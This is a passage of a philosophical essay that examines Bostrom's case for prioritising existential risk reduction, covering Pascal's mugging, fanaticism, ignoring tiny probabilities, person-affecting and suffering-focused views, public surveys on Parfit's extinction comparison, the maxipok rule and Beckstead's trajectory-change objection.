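Bostrom considers reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ and gives the largest estimate, 10⁵² lives, a 1% chance of being correct. Together, these figures imply a one in 10²² chance of making the difference to that many lives. In a note, he warns about extremely small chances and mentions infinite values, but he leaves both problems aside. He had published a short dialogue about small chances four years earlier.

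### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising to bring back many times the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He might put the chance of getting 100 livres back at one in a thousand, but he thinks getting 20,000 back is much less likely because he doubts the man has that much.

The mugger then claims to have magical powers, with which he can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

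10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days.

Pascal maximises expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

He could have used his earlier defence again. If every tenfold increase in the promise made it at least ten times less believable, no promise would be big enough to persuade him. But he would need a reason to think that belief always falls that fast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem in the 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, pointed out that the chance of the mugger doing the opposite of what he promises would have to cancel the chance of him keeping his word exactly. With enough at stake, any tiny difference between the two probabilities would decide the matter.

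The chance in Bostrom's result is a million times smaller than the one Pascal gives the mugger. Balfour combines the two cases in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a mugger uses research on existential risk to rob a descendant of Pascal's. Bostrom's case has some evidence behind it, since astronomers have measured how much matter is within reach, while the original mugger offers only his word. But those measurements don't show that anything we do would reduce existential risk by 10⁻²⁰.

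Pascal's reasoning is an example of fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines this as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, some finite value *V* is large enough that a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. This follows if we maximise expected value and value has no upper limit, because *V* only has to be greater than *v*/ε.

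### The devil's tickets

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that has a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. He then keeps offering new exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. Each exchange therefore multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99.

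| Exchanges accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | Less than 1 in 10²¹ |

If you accept every offer, you will almost certainly die tonight. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless", which is nearly the same as fanatical, if it implies that you should accept them all. A "timid" theory implies that you should stop somewhere, but then at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in the chance of winning it.

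Timidity about saving lives has a consequence that is especially hard to accept. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of being switched on and, if it is, will save 1,000 people. An engineer modifies it to save 10,000, but with a 1% chance of a fault that reduces the number to 999. This seems a clear improvement. She then makes it save 100,000, or 998 if there is a fault, and continues this pattern. After 1,000 modifications, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and saves nobody if the fault occurs. If every modification was an improvement, the last machine is better than the first. A timid theory may imply that it is not, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%.

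The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You could then say that every exchange was an improvement even though the last ticket is worse than the first. But whichever ticket you chose from the whole series, you would prefer some other one. Beckstead and Thomas don't examine this option in depth, though they accept that their arguments could be read as supporting it.

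Being unsure which theory is right doesn't provide an easy compromise. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you maximise expected value across the theories, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes you reckless too.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can ignore it when it gives bad results. This is a sensible answer in the case of the devil, but it helps less with Bostrom's argument, where people disagree about whether the result is bad.

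### The case for fanaticism

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This is a good reason to distrust snap judgements, but it doesn't show that careful thought would favour fanaticism.

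His best arguments concern things we can't affect. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an article on utilitarianism.net, gives a simpler version that works with any small probability. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of creating 1,000,001. A distant planet that you can't influence has anywhere from 0 to 999,999 happy inhabitants, with every number equally likely. Your gamble happens to succeed only if that planet is empty.

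If you play safe, the total number of lives is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000,000. If you gamble, the possible totals are the same, except that 1,000,001 replaces 1,000,000. The gamble therefore gives the better range of totals. But you can't change the planet's population, so it shouldn't affect your choice. So the gamble must also be better when you leave the planet out.

Wilkinson's own version doesn't need the link between the gamble and the distant events. It works if you are uncertain enough about how much good those events contain, across a wide enough range of possible values. In his example, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option while they are uncertain about life in the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever archaeologists discovered.

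The main difficulty is that the principles behind these arguments conflict when a gamble has infinitely many possible outcomes. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows this with a game in which you toss a coin until it lands heads, creating 2ⁿ happy lives if that takes *n* tosses. A slightly worse game creates 2ⁿ − 1 lives. If distant events are irrelevant, playing the better game both here and on another planet must be better than playing the worse one in both places.

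However, we can arrange the two worse games so that a second coin decides which planet gets one life and which gets twice the better game's prize, minus one. Each planet then has exactly the same chances as in the worse game, but together they get 1 + (2 × 2ⁿ − 1) lives, the same as two copies of the better game. So the worse pair is just as good as the better pair.

A defender of fanaticism can say that distant events are irrelevant only when the number of possible outcomes is finite. The argument about the planet still works under that restriction, but the principle looks less obvious once it needs an exception.

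### Ignoring very small probabilities

Pascal could have kept his wallet by treating a chance of one in 10 quadrillion as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli recommended something similar in a letter of 1714. Smith (2014) argued in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* that rationality doesn't require us to consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. As Wilkinson explains the argument, people can't calculate with unlimited precision, so any rule for making decisions must allow a margin of error. Since we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, this margin lets us also ignore those with a probability very close to zero.

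Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, says that we *should* treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. People often defend expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many repeats of the same gamble. Monton replies that we live only once, and not long enough to expect to win such gambles.

Wilkinson replies to Smith that the margin of error keeps growing. If we may ignore probabilities below ε, and that threshold also needs a margin of error, we may ignore probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities. He replies to Monton that gambles can average out across the countless people whose choices affect how well the world goes. This reply is weak for existential risk, because a million people who each slightly reduce the same danger are all betting on one outcome, humanity's survival, so their gambles don't average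 out.

Deciding which probabilities to ignore is also hard. Suppose a ticket gives you an even chance of ten more happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely, and if you ignored them all the ticket would be worthless. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst outcomes whose combined probability is below some threshold, except to break ties. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) argues that some procedures for deciding which small probabilities count lead back to fanaticism.

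Even the repaired rule permits shocking choices. With a threshold of one in a million, it would let you accept a 0.9 in a million chance of causing human extinction in return for a slightly better cup of tea. If a million people each took that risk independently, the chance of extinction would be about 59%.

### An upper limit on value

We could also stop the devil by saying there is a limit to how good an outcome can be. If the best possible future is worth at most a million times as much as some modest good, it isn't worth giving up that good for any chance below one in a million.

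*Beyond Existential Risk*, published in January 2026, gives an intuitive reason to believe in a limit. It describes a future in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, living happily and freely, with very little suffering and no damage to nature. By common sense, giving up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would not be justified, however good the better one might be.

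How much Bostrom's results shrink depends on where the limit lies. Suppose each additional future life adds less value, so that the total approaches a ceiling equal to 10¹⁶ lives at full value and reaches half of it when 10¹⁶ people have lived. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk, applied to the Earth-bound estimate, is then worth 50 million lives instead of 100 million. His 10⁻²⁰ reduction is worth a millionth of one life instead of 10³⁰ lives. With a ceiling of 10¹⁰ lives, even the Earth-bound result falls to about 100 lives. The intuition about utopia doesn't determine the ceiling.

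A limit also makes the value of helping people depend on what happens elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. They find a lower limit even less plausible, because it would mean that extra suffering mattered less and less as the total grew.

Ordinary caution about risk isn't enough to avoid fanaticism. Under Lara Buchak's theory of risk, for instance, a cautious person can give a small chance of winning less weight than its probability. But as long as that weight is above zero and value has no limit, a large enough prize can still make up for the lower weight.

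### Infinite value

Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite gain, however small, above any guaranteed finite gain. Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000, who could prevent one death from malaria for certain or pay for research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of allowing blissful minds to exist for ever. It has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. By the same reasoning, its expected value would also exceed that of saving Bostrom's 10⁵² lives.

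In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom considers the possibility that the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Adding or removing a finite number of lives would then leave the totals unchanged, so a theory that ranks outcomes only by their totals would rank human survival and extinction equally. The 2013 calculation therefore works only if the universe is finite or there is a better way to compare infinite ones.

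### Which chances are tiny in Bostrom's argument?

The chance of a catastrophe isn't tiny on any of the main estimates. Even the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction by 2100 is far above any probability that Smith or Monton would have us ignore. The doubtful probabilities are the chance that a particular effort will prevent the catastrophe and the chance that the future will contain as many as 10⁵² lives.

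An effort's chance of success depends partly on who makes it. Bostrom notes that any state with a space industry could build a defence against asteroids for the whole world. Such a defence would probably work, though natural risks are so low that it might never be needed. If a government could reduce total risk by a tenth of a percentage point, it would have a one in a thousand chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and we don't usually think it fanatical to act on odds like that.

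A single donor's chance is much smaller, but donors can act together. If a million people jointly reduce the risk by one percentage point, the average contribution is 10⁻⁸, the same as the reduction in Bostrom's Earth-bound result. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* compares this to looking both ways before crossing the road, which makes little difference on any one occasion but a great deal over a lifetime and across a population. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, likewise finds it hard to dismiss longtermist projects for their low odds without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to put extinction first even if the chance of preventing it were one in a quadrillion.

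A 10⁻²⁰ reduction in risk fails this test. Even if all eight billion people alive today each achieved it, the total reduction would be less than one in ten billion. Bostrom's suggestion that "even the tiniest reduction" in risk beats saving a billion lives therefore depends on something close to fanaticism.

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that people who ignore very small probabilities can still be longtermists. This seems right if the probability of lasting safety is around 1%, because they can then think the future enormously valuable without relying on the 10⁵² estimate. It is much less clear if the probability is closer to Thorstad's 10⁻¹⁵.

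In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, a blog post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky says that he sees no obvious flaw in the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste" and gives it some weight. But he won't let it dominate his decisions, because it relies on specific predictions about the distant future that are based on little except speculation. He also doubts that accepting it fully would change much in practice, because doing good now can improve the far future too.

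Elsewhere Karnofsky suggests a way to allow for weak evidence. Suppose you expect from experience that the value of your actions follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If you then estimate the value of one action as *X*, with a standard error of *s*, your combined estimate should be *X*/(1 + *s*²). An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes 5, but an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. When the error grows along with the estimate, a larger estimate ends up counting for less.

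This would protect Pascal from the mugger, but it depends heavily on the bell curve, which treats actions of extraordinary value as practically impossible from the start. If a few actions do matter vastly more than the rest, a curve that allows for them would reduce large estimates by much less. To choose between the curves, we would need evidence about the world, not just a wish to avoid being mugged.

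## Does the case depend on utilitarianism?

Bostrom's calculation assumes the total view, which many people reject. Even without it, almost any moral outlook gives us strong reason to prevent extinction, since a sudden extinction would kill everyone alive. The stronger conclusion, that preventing existential catastrophe should come before nearly everything else, requires the stakes to be vastly greater than those of poverty or disease. In Bostrom's calculation, the lives of future people make them so. He offers several other grounds for prevention, but accepts that its priority may vary substantially between moral theories.

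### Bostrom's other grounds

Bostrom's simplest argument extends judgements that hardly anyone disputes. If a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then omnicide, the killing of everyone, is presumably wrong too. And if we have more reason to prevent a natural disaster the more people it would kill, we have most reason to prevent one that would kill us all. This suggests a strong reason to prevent extinction, but because the argument counts only deaths, it can't explain Parfit's judgement about the last 1%, or why a permanent plateau in which nobody dies early would be bad.

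The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, starts instead from loyalty to the future of humanity, which he describes as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Extinction would end it and stagnation might stunt it, so Adams's view covers more of Bostrom's four classes than the argument from omnicide. But Adams cares about the shape and continuity of human history as well as the quality of the lives in it. A project that could last ten times as long isn't obviously ten times as important. Justice today is also part of the project, so someone loyal to it need not put safety first.

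Others think humanity is worth conserving for its own sake, as a great painting is. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) discusses Johann Frick's version of this view, which appeals to our intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Frick's version explains why people want humanity to continue without wanting the largest possible population. Mogensen doubts that humanity deserves to be conserved in this way. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust the end of humankind would not be a special tragedy, and anyone who wants to conserve valuable things should also mourn the species that people are wiping out. Fanciullo argues in *Why prevent human extinction?* that values like these can also conflict with the welfare of future people, and that they give us no way to settle the conflict.

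We may also owe something to the dead. Bostrom suggests that we are custodians of an inheritance and shouldn't be "the failing link in the chain of generations". In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019), Kaczmarek and Beard argue that even if humanity unanimously decided to die out, dying out would wrong those forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that coming into existence is an important benefit. If she is right, the duty to ancestors relies on much the same claim that person-affecting views deny. A simpler difficulty is that if a soldier died so that his grandchildren could be free,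 and they were, he got what he died for even if humanity ends a thousand years later.

Religious believers have a further reason to reduce existential risk, since God might be displeased if we destroyed his creation or let it come to harm through negligence. Bostrom sees no reason for even those who would welcome an apocalypse brought about by God to hold back from preventing other disasters, because mortals could hardly thwart God. Religion could support a very strict duty to prevent such disasters, though how that duty ranks against feeding the poor depends on the religion.

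Existential catastrophe would also frustrate many strong preferences, which may run deeper than people realise. Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* describes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's example of a world where everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but Scheffler thinks humanity's imminent end would threaten our ability to care about other things far more than the prospect of our own deaths does. If so, extinction can be very bad for people alive today even when it doesn't shorten their lives. However, most of them would surely be reassured to learn that humanity had another ten thousand years, so their preferences don't give a billion years anything like the weight it has in Bostrom's calculation.

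Finally, Bostrom thinks it plausible that most of the world's people would favour reducing existential risk after informed deliberation, even if future people had no vote. Surveys now provide some evidence about what people think before deliberating. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63% agreed. But when 251 Americans ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be 30% for reducing it to deserve top priority. A survey of 143 people in China gave medians of 15% and 40%.

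In another of their experiments, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes, but their priorities didn't change. A short lesson isn't the deliberation Bostrom has in mind, and longer discussion might have a different effect. So far, though, the public seems to accept that we have good reason to prevent extinction but to reject the idea that doing so outranks everything else.

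### If creating happy people is not a gain

On a person-affecting view, as Bostrom (2003) noted, only harm to past or ongoing lives counts, which excludes nearly all of the 10¹⁶ lives in the Earth-bound estimate. That leaves the deaths of about eight billion people. If they lose an average of 40 years each, the total is 320 billion years of life.

Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is then worth 80 lives instead of 100 million. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would still save 80 million lives in expectation, enough to justify a great deal of public spending. On this view, prevention has to be compared with other ways of saving lives, and it may often be the better choice.

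Thorstad observes that many moral objections to longtermism, such as an appeal to people's right to pursue their own projects, are hard to sustain when longtermists claim to do thousands or millions of times more good. But the view that creating happy people is not a gain may survive even astronomical estimates of the number of future lives, because if one extra happy life adds no value, 10⁵² of them add none either.

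But this leaves out futures in which people survive and live badly. Nick Beckstead discusses an example of Parfit's in the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*. A community adopts a policy of using up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The policy also changes who is born, so the later people can't say that it made them worse off than they would have been. Most people still think the policy is wrong. Beckstead argues that, whatever makes the policy wrong, avoiding it matters in proportion to the number of people who would live under those conditions.

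If he is right, someone who sees no value in creating happy people can still think that preventing a permanent tyranny is astronomically important. On that view, extinction would be only as bad as its effects on the people alive at the time. This fits poorly with Bostrom's concept, which treats its four classes of catastrophe as comparably serious.

### Could existing people have an astronomical stake?

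Bostrom replies that some individuals might live for an extraordinarily long time. Once technology is mature, people whose minds run on computers, or whose bodies can be repaired indefinitely, would have no fixed lifespan. The amount of life they could have would depend on the resources they controlled. He argues that even on a person-affecting view, we should judge a mature civilisation by its prospects over the rest of the universe's lifetime.

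For people alive today, this matters only if the technology arrives before they die. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all eight billion of them will live for a billion years if humanity avoids catastrophe. Their expected stake is then 8 × 10¹⁶ years of life, and the 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth 800 million years instead of 3,200. This restores much of the value lost by adopting the person-affecting view. But the calculation assumes that the billionth year of a life is worth as much as the fortieth, and that whoever is alive by then is still the same person in the sense that matters, both of which are doubtful.

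Bostrom recognised in 2003 that the prospect of long lives is also a reason not to delay. In a simple example, everyone can expect 40 more years, and a new technology will either kill them all at once or give each of them another 1,000. If only years of life matter, the technology is worth the risk as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 96%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion with more elaborate models. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that from a person-affecting stance even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. In a preface he stresses that he has left out the impersonal case for minimising existential risk, along with other factors that matter to an overall judgement. Still, the result limits his 2013 reply, because very long lives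 can make the stakes astronomical for existing people without making safety their first priority.

### Does it matter when humanity ends?

Humanity will die out eventually, and Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an impersonal standpoint it doesn't matter exactly when. We do have personal reasons to want successors who will remember us and value our work, much as people want children. Severe suffering among those successors can outweigh these reasons. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds the impersonal argument convincing. Bostrom mentions Lenman only in a note, as someone who is largely indifferent to the timing as long as extinction doesn't come too soon.

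On Lenman's view, each generation has a reason to prevent its own extinction, because whenever extinction comes, it will be too soon for the people then alive who wanted successors. But nobody has much reason to prefer a future of a billion years to one of a million. His view therefore supports prevention now, but not Bostrom's claim that the stakes are astronomical. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson argues that moral theories which reject longtermism this firmly have severe theoretical drawbacks, and he suspects that accepting longtermism would have less serious ones.

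### If preventing suffering comes first

Negative utilitarians go further than Lenman, holding that one outcome is worse than another if it contains more suffering, however much happiness either contains. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that they should therefore welcome a weapon that killed everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen points out that this follows only if the weapon kills every creature that can suffer, since human extinction alone would leave other animals to suffer. He adds that few philosophers today take negative utilitarianism seriously.

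More of them accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy one doesn't make it better. This view also seems to favour extinction, because any large future will include some miserable people and nothing appears to count in its favour.

Mogensen shows that the inference fails, using examples like this one, where the numbers stand for lifetime wellbeing:

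| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

B is no worse than A, because it only adds a life worth living. C is better than B, because the same people have more total wellbeing and share it equally. So C can't be worse than A, even though Ann is worse off and the only other change is an extra life that supposedly counts for nothing. Adding a good life can evidently offset a loss, and a future with many happy people and a few miserable ones need not be worse than extinction.

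Extra lives can offset gains in the same way. Suppose Ann's wellbeing rises from 5 to 6 and Ben is added at 1. This outcome is worse than one where both have 5, which is itself no better than Ann alone at 5, so Ann's gain hasn't improved the world overall. A believer in the asymmetry may therefore be unable to say that survival is better than extinction, even if humanity has some further value of its own. The asymmetry is still disputed. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, defends it against two of Jeff McMahan's arguments.

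Survival looks worse to someone who adds up happiness and suffering but gives suffering much more weight. If misery counts 100 times as much as equally intense happiness, and 98 of every hundred lives are happy and two are miserable, those hundred lives score 98 − 200 = −102. Survival then does harm on balance, and space settlement increases the harm. As Mogensen notes, suffering on an Earth without humans will end within one or two billion years, when the seas boil away, while a surviving humanity could spread it much further. Humanity might also relieve suffering that would otherwise continue, so the result depends on a forecast as well as on the weights. Someone who holds this view and accepts the gloomiest forecast still has a strong reason to prevent futures full of misery, but not to prevent extinction.

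### If we don't know what is valuable

Nobody can be certain which of these views is right, and Bostrom argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution. Suppose some event would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effect. We aren't sure whether biodiversity is valuable in itself, but we are sure that losing it wouldn't be good, so we should prefer that the event not happen. This reasoning depends on our being sure that the loss wouldn't be good. We can't be sure of that with extinction, because some moral views imply that it would be good.

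One way to handle this is to average the verdicts of different theories, weighted by how likely each is to be correct. If you give the total view a 10% chance, the 10⁻⁸ reduction is worth about ten million lives on the Earth-bound estimate, even if the other 90% goes to a person-affecting view on which it is worth 80 lives. The theory with the highest stakes then largely determines the result, as in the problem of tiny chances. It isn't clear that we can compare stakes between theories in this way, and theories that give suffering enormous weight could dominate the average in the opposite direction. Mogensen thinks averaging tends towards pessimism. For example, some plausible theories treat inequality as bad in itself and others treat it as neutral, but none treats it as good, so the average counts it against the future.

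Bostrom also argues, without relying on any such comparison, that if we are deeply confused about what matters, we should preserve, and if possible improve, our ability to find out and act on the answer. He wants humanity to become wiser, better coordinated and more capable without corrupting its values. Extinction is irreversible, whereas a surviving humanity could still choose to end itself. In a note, he says that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely case that it decides, after long and careful deliberation, that a quick end would be better.

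This gives pessimists a reason to support survival, provided that survivors would use the option well. For example, the future might have an even chance of being worth +100 or −200 by whatever standard is correct. Survival would then be worth 50 in expectation if survivors always recognised and stopped the bad future, and −50 if they never did. They would need to stop it more than half the time for survival to have positive expected value.

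There are reasons to doubt that they would. Bad futures are more likely to have cruel or indifferent people in charge, who are the least likely to stop them. Mogensen reports the worry that, given how we treat animals, we might also mistreat any digital minds we come to regard as tools. Moral progress is real but uneven. Most countries abolished slavery, and many of them later adopted factory farming. It may also become too late to change course, because a civilisation spread over many star systems would find it very hard to agree on a change, let alone enforce one.

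Bostrom recognises part of the problem when he imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed ideal but was dismally flawed. Option value is therefore a good argument for keeping humanity wise and free to change its mind, but a weaker one for survival under any conditions.

### How people judge Parfit's comparison

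Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the last 1%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 people in Britain. They changed his war to an unspecified catastrophe and his 99% to 80%, to make recovery seem more plausible. Participants first ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

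The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. Besides the basic question, there was one about zebras, one in which the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, one with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and one in which survivors would go on to enjoy a very long and much better future. The team then repeated all five with 855 Americans, and the first and last with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause. These are the percentages who thought the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference:

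| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction was correct. The pattern was similar in each sample of the public, though the effect of sterilisation in the United States was not quite statistically significant. The figures exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, including about a third of the Oxford students who were asked the basic question.

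Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder doubled the proportion who agreed with Parfit, which supports this conclusion. But about half the British participants and most of the Americans still disagreed with him after the reminder. Large majorities agreed only when participants were told that the future would be excellent, which is a factual claim rather than a moral argument.

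Those majorities also don't show that people accept the total view. Participants given the utopian version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever, so someone with Adams's loyalties had as much reason to agree with Parfit as a utilitarian did. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad, but when asked whether an extra happy person makes the world better, respondents averaged 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

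Coleman and colleagues later found that between 66% and 70% of people in three American and Chinese samples thought extinction within a century would be bad. They didn't repeat Parfit's comparison, but they asked Americans for their reasons. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

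## When is maximising the chance of an OK outcome the right rule?

An altruist who follows maxipok compares actions only by the probability that humanity will avoid existential catastrophe. If that probability is the same for two actions, the rule ranks them equally, even when one would lead to a far better future. Critics attack this feature, which also makes maxipok easy to state.

### A rule of thumb for impersonal altruism

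Bostrom calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", and he accepts that we have moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He means it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it doesn't override what a parent owes a child or a debtor owes a lender. He thinks a rule is useful because such altruism is scarce. If reducing existential risk does many orders of magnitude more good than other causes, people who spread their efforts over projects that merely feel good will forgo most of the good they could have done.

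Bostrom makes his case for maxipok conditional in his final section, where he writes that making the right decision reduces to following it "given certain assumptions". He had been blunter in "Astronomical Waste", where he said that for total utilitarians who are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes that line.

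### How maxipok differs from similar rules

Maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome, is very different from maxipok despite the similar name. Because nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, the worst case is imminent extinction whatever we do. Bostrom gives the example of a change in the vacuum of space that might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could destroy us at any moment.

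Suppose a government can spend its money on a festival or on vaccines that cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 10%. In the worst case everyone dies either way, and the festival at least gives them a good time first, so maximin favours the festival. Bostrom finds this implication tempting but implausible. Maxipok favours the vaccines because it takes account of how likely the worst case is. (In welfare economics, "maximin" has another sense, due to John Rawls, of doing the best for the worst-off classes. Bostrom's criticism doesn't necessarily affect that version.)

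Following maxipok can lead to different choices from minimising the risk of extinction alone. Suppose a system of global surveillance would lower the chance of extinction from 5% to 3% but raise the chance of a permanent and ruinous tyranny from 2% to 6%. Someone concerned only with extinction would accept the system, but a follower of maxipok would reject it because total existential risk would rise from 7% to 9%. In a note, Bostrom warns that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone, or to censor dangerous information indefinitely, would itself create very significant existential risks unless there were adequate safeguards.

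Maxipok doesn't prioritise faster progress, because Bostrom thinks, as he did in 2003, that a delay matters little compared with the chance of losing everything. He does think humanity must reach technological maturity eventually, and he compares our situation to that of a rocket in mid-air. The rocket could hover for a while by burning just enough fuel, but it would crash when the fuel ran out. It does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. This is a reason not to halt technological progress for good, but Bostrom isn't recommending haste. He adds that a civilisation might doom itself by acquiring certain technologies before it has enough insight and coordination to handle them.

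The rule also leaves open how to reduce risk. One follower of maxipok might build a defence against asteroids, and another might work on education, forecasting or moral philosophy. Bostrom expects that if reducing existential risk really is a highly deserving cause, anything that makes society better at recognising important truths and acting on them will bring more resources to it.

### Beckstead's objection

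Three months after Bostrom's paper appeared, Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepted that the long-term future matters most but denied that this makes reducing existential risk the priority. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The expected value of the future is astronomically great, so what matters most is making the most of humanity's long-term potential.
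2. We can do this by making existential catastrophe less likely, but also by making the future better in the event that humanity avoids catastrophe.
3. Bostrom gives reasons for putting existential risk ahead of helping people now and ahead of speeding up progress. He gives no general reason for putting it ahead of other lasting improvements.
4. A vast future therefore supports making the future go as well as possible, and it remains an open question whether reducing existential risk is the best way to do that.

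Beckstead calls a lasting change of this kind a trajectory change. He counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example, but here the term excludes changes that work by preventing one. He contrasts a trajectory change with Edison's invention of the light bulb, which mostly brought forward something that someone else would have invented later. The United States Constitution, by contrast, came from one particular group of men, could easily have been different, and is now hard to alter.

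The size of the future doesn't determine whether it is better to reduce existential risk or to improve the future if we survive, because it multiplies the value of both. Let *V* be the value of the future if humanity survives, and suppose the chance of survival is 80%. Reducing existential risk by 10⁻⁸, as in Bostrom's Earth-bound result, is worth 10⁻⁸ × *V*. Making the surviving future permanently better by one part in a million is worth 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*, which is 80 times as much. The ratio is the same whether *V* is 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵². Extinction is a far bigger loss than one millionth of the future, but Beckstead points out that the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on. It also matters how much we can do about a problem and how many people are already working on it.

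Beckstead agrees that future people could usually solve any problem we can solve now. But a flaw could still last, because people whose values had changed might not see it as a problem, and because some arrangements become too entrenched to be worth replacing. Keyboards, for example, still have the layout of early typewriters.

Beckstead concludes that trajectory changes are a reason to prefer broad work, such as improving education, science and political systems or spreading humanitarian values, because nobody can foresee which specific change will matter. This is the weakest part of his case, because if we can't predict an action's effects over thousands of years, we also can't easily say whether they will be good. He admits that their size would be extremely hard to estimate. Still, his objection to the inference stands, since it requires only that some lasting improvements might compete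 with reducing risk.

### Bostrom's reply

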